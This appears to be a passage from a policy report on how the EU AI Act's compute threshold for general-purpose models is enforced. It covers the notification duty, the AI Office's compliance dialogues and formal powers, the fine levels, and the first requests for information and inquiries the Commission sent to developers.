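In enforcement, the threshold mainly determines when companies must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* omits the number and says providers must notify when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* likewise refers to the most advanced models.

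This wording was accurate enough when the threshold covered two models, but in 2026 it could mislead. A company planning to train a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might reasonably conclude that its model was not among the most advanced and that it didn't need to notify the Commission. Article 52 would still require it to do so, though the company could then argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

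After notification, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's risk assessments and safeguards with them. It had been holding these dialogues for a year before August 2026 and planned to continue or intensify them. If they are not enough, it can use its formal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers include evaluating a model before its release.

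The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of 500 million euros, the fixed amount is higher, so a company with a turnover of 50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. This mattered little when the only companies training models above the threshold were very large, like Google, or had backers as large as OpenAI's. It matters more as smaller developers become able to afford 10^25 operations. The same maximum applies to breaches of the ordinary duties, but developers that cross the threshold take on additional duties that they can be fined for breaching.

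*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies' leading models are very probably far above 10^25 FLOP, so these inquiries do little to test the threshold. It would be better tested if a developer whose model was just above it contested the classification, or if the Commission tried to designate a very capable model below it as posing systemic risk.

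On 16 November the AI Office also presented a review of recent technology to the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society groups. According to Uuk, the review covered models' capabilities, safety incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission would need this kind of evidence to justify a new threshold. Publishing the evidence with the new number would answer Hooker's complaint more fully than the short explanation of December 2023 did.
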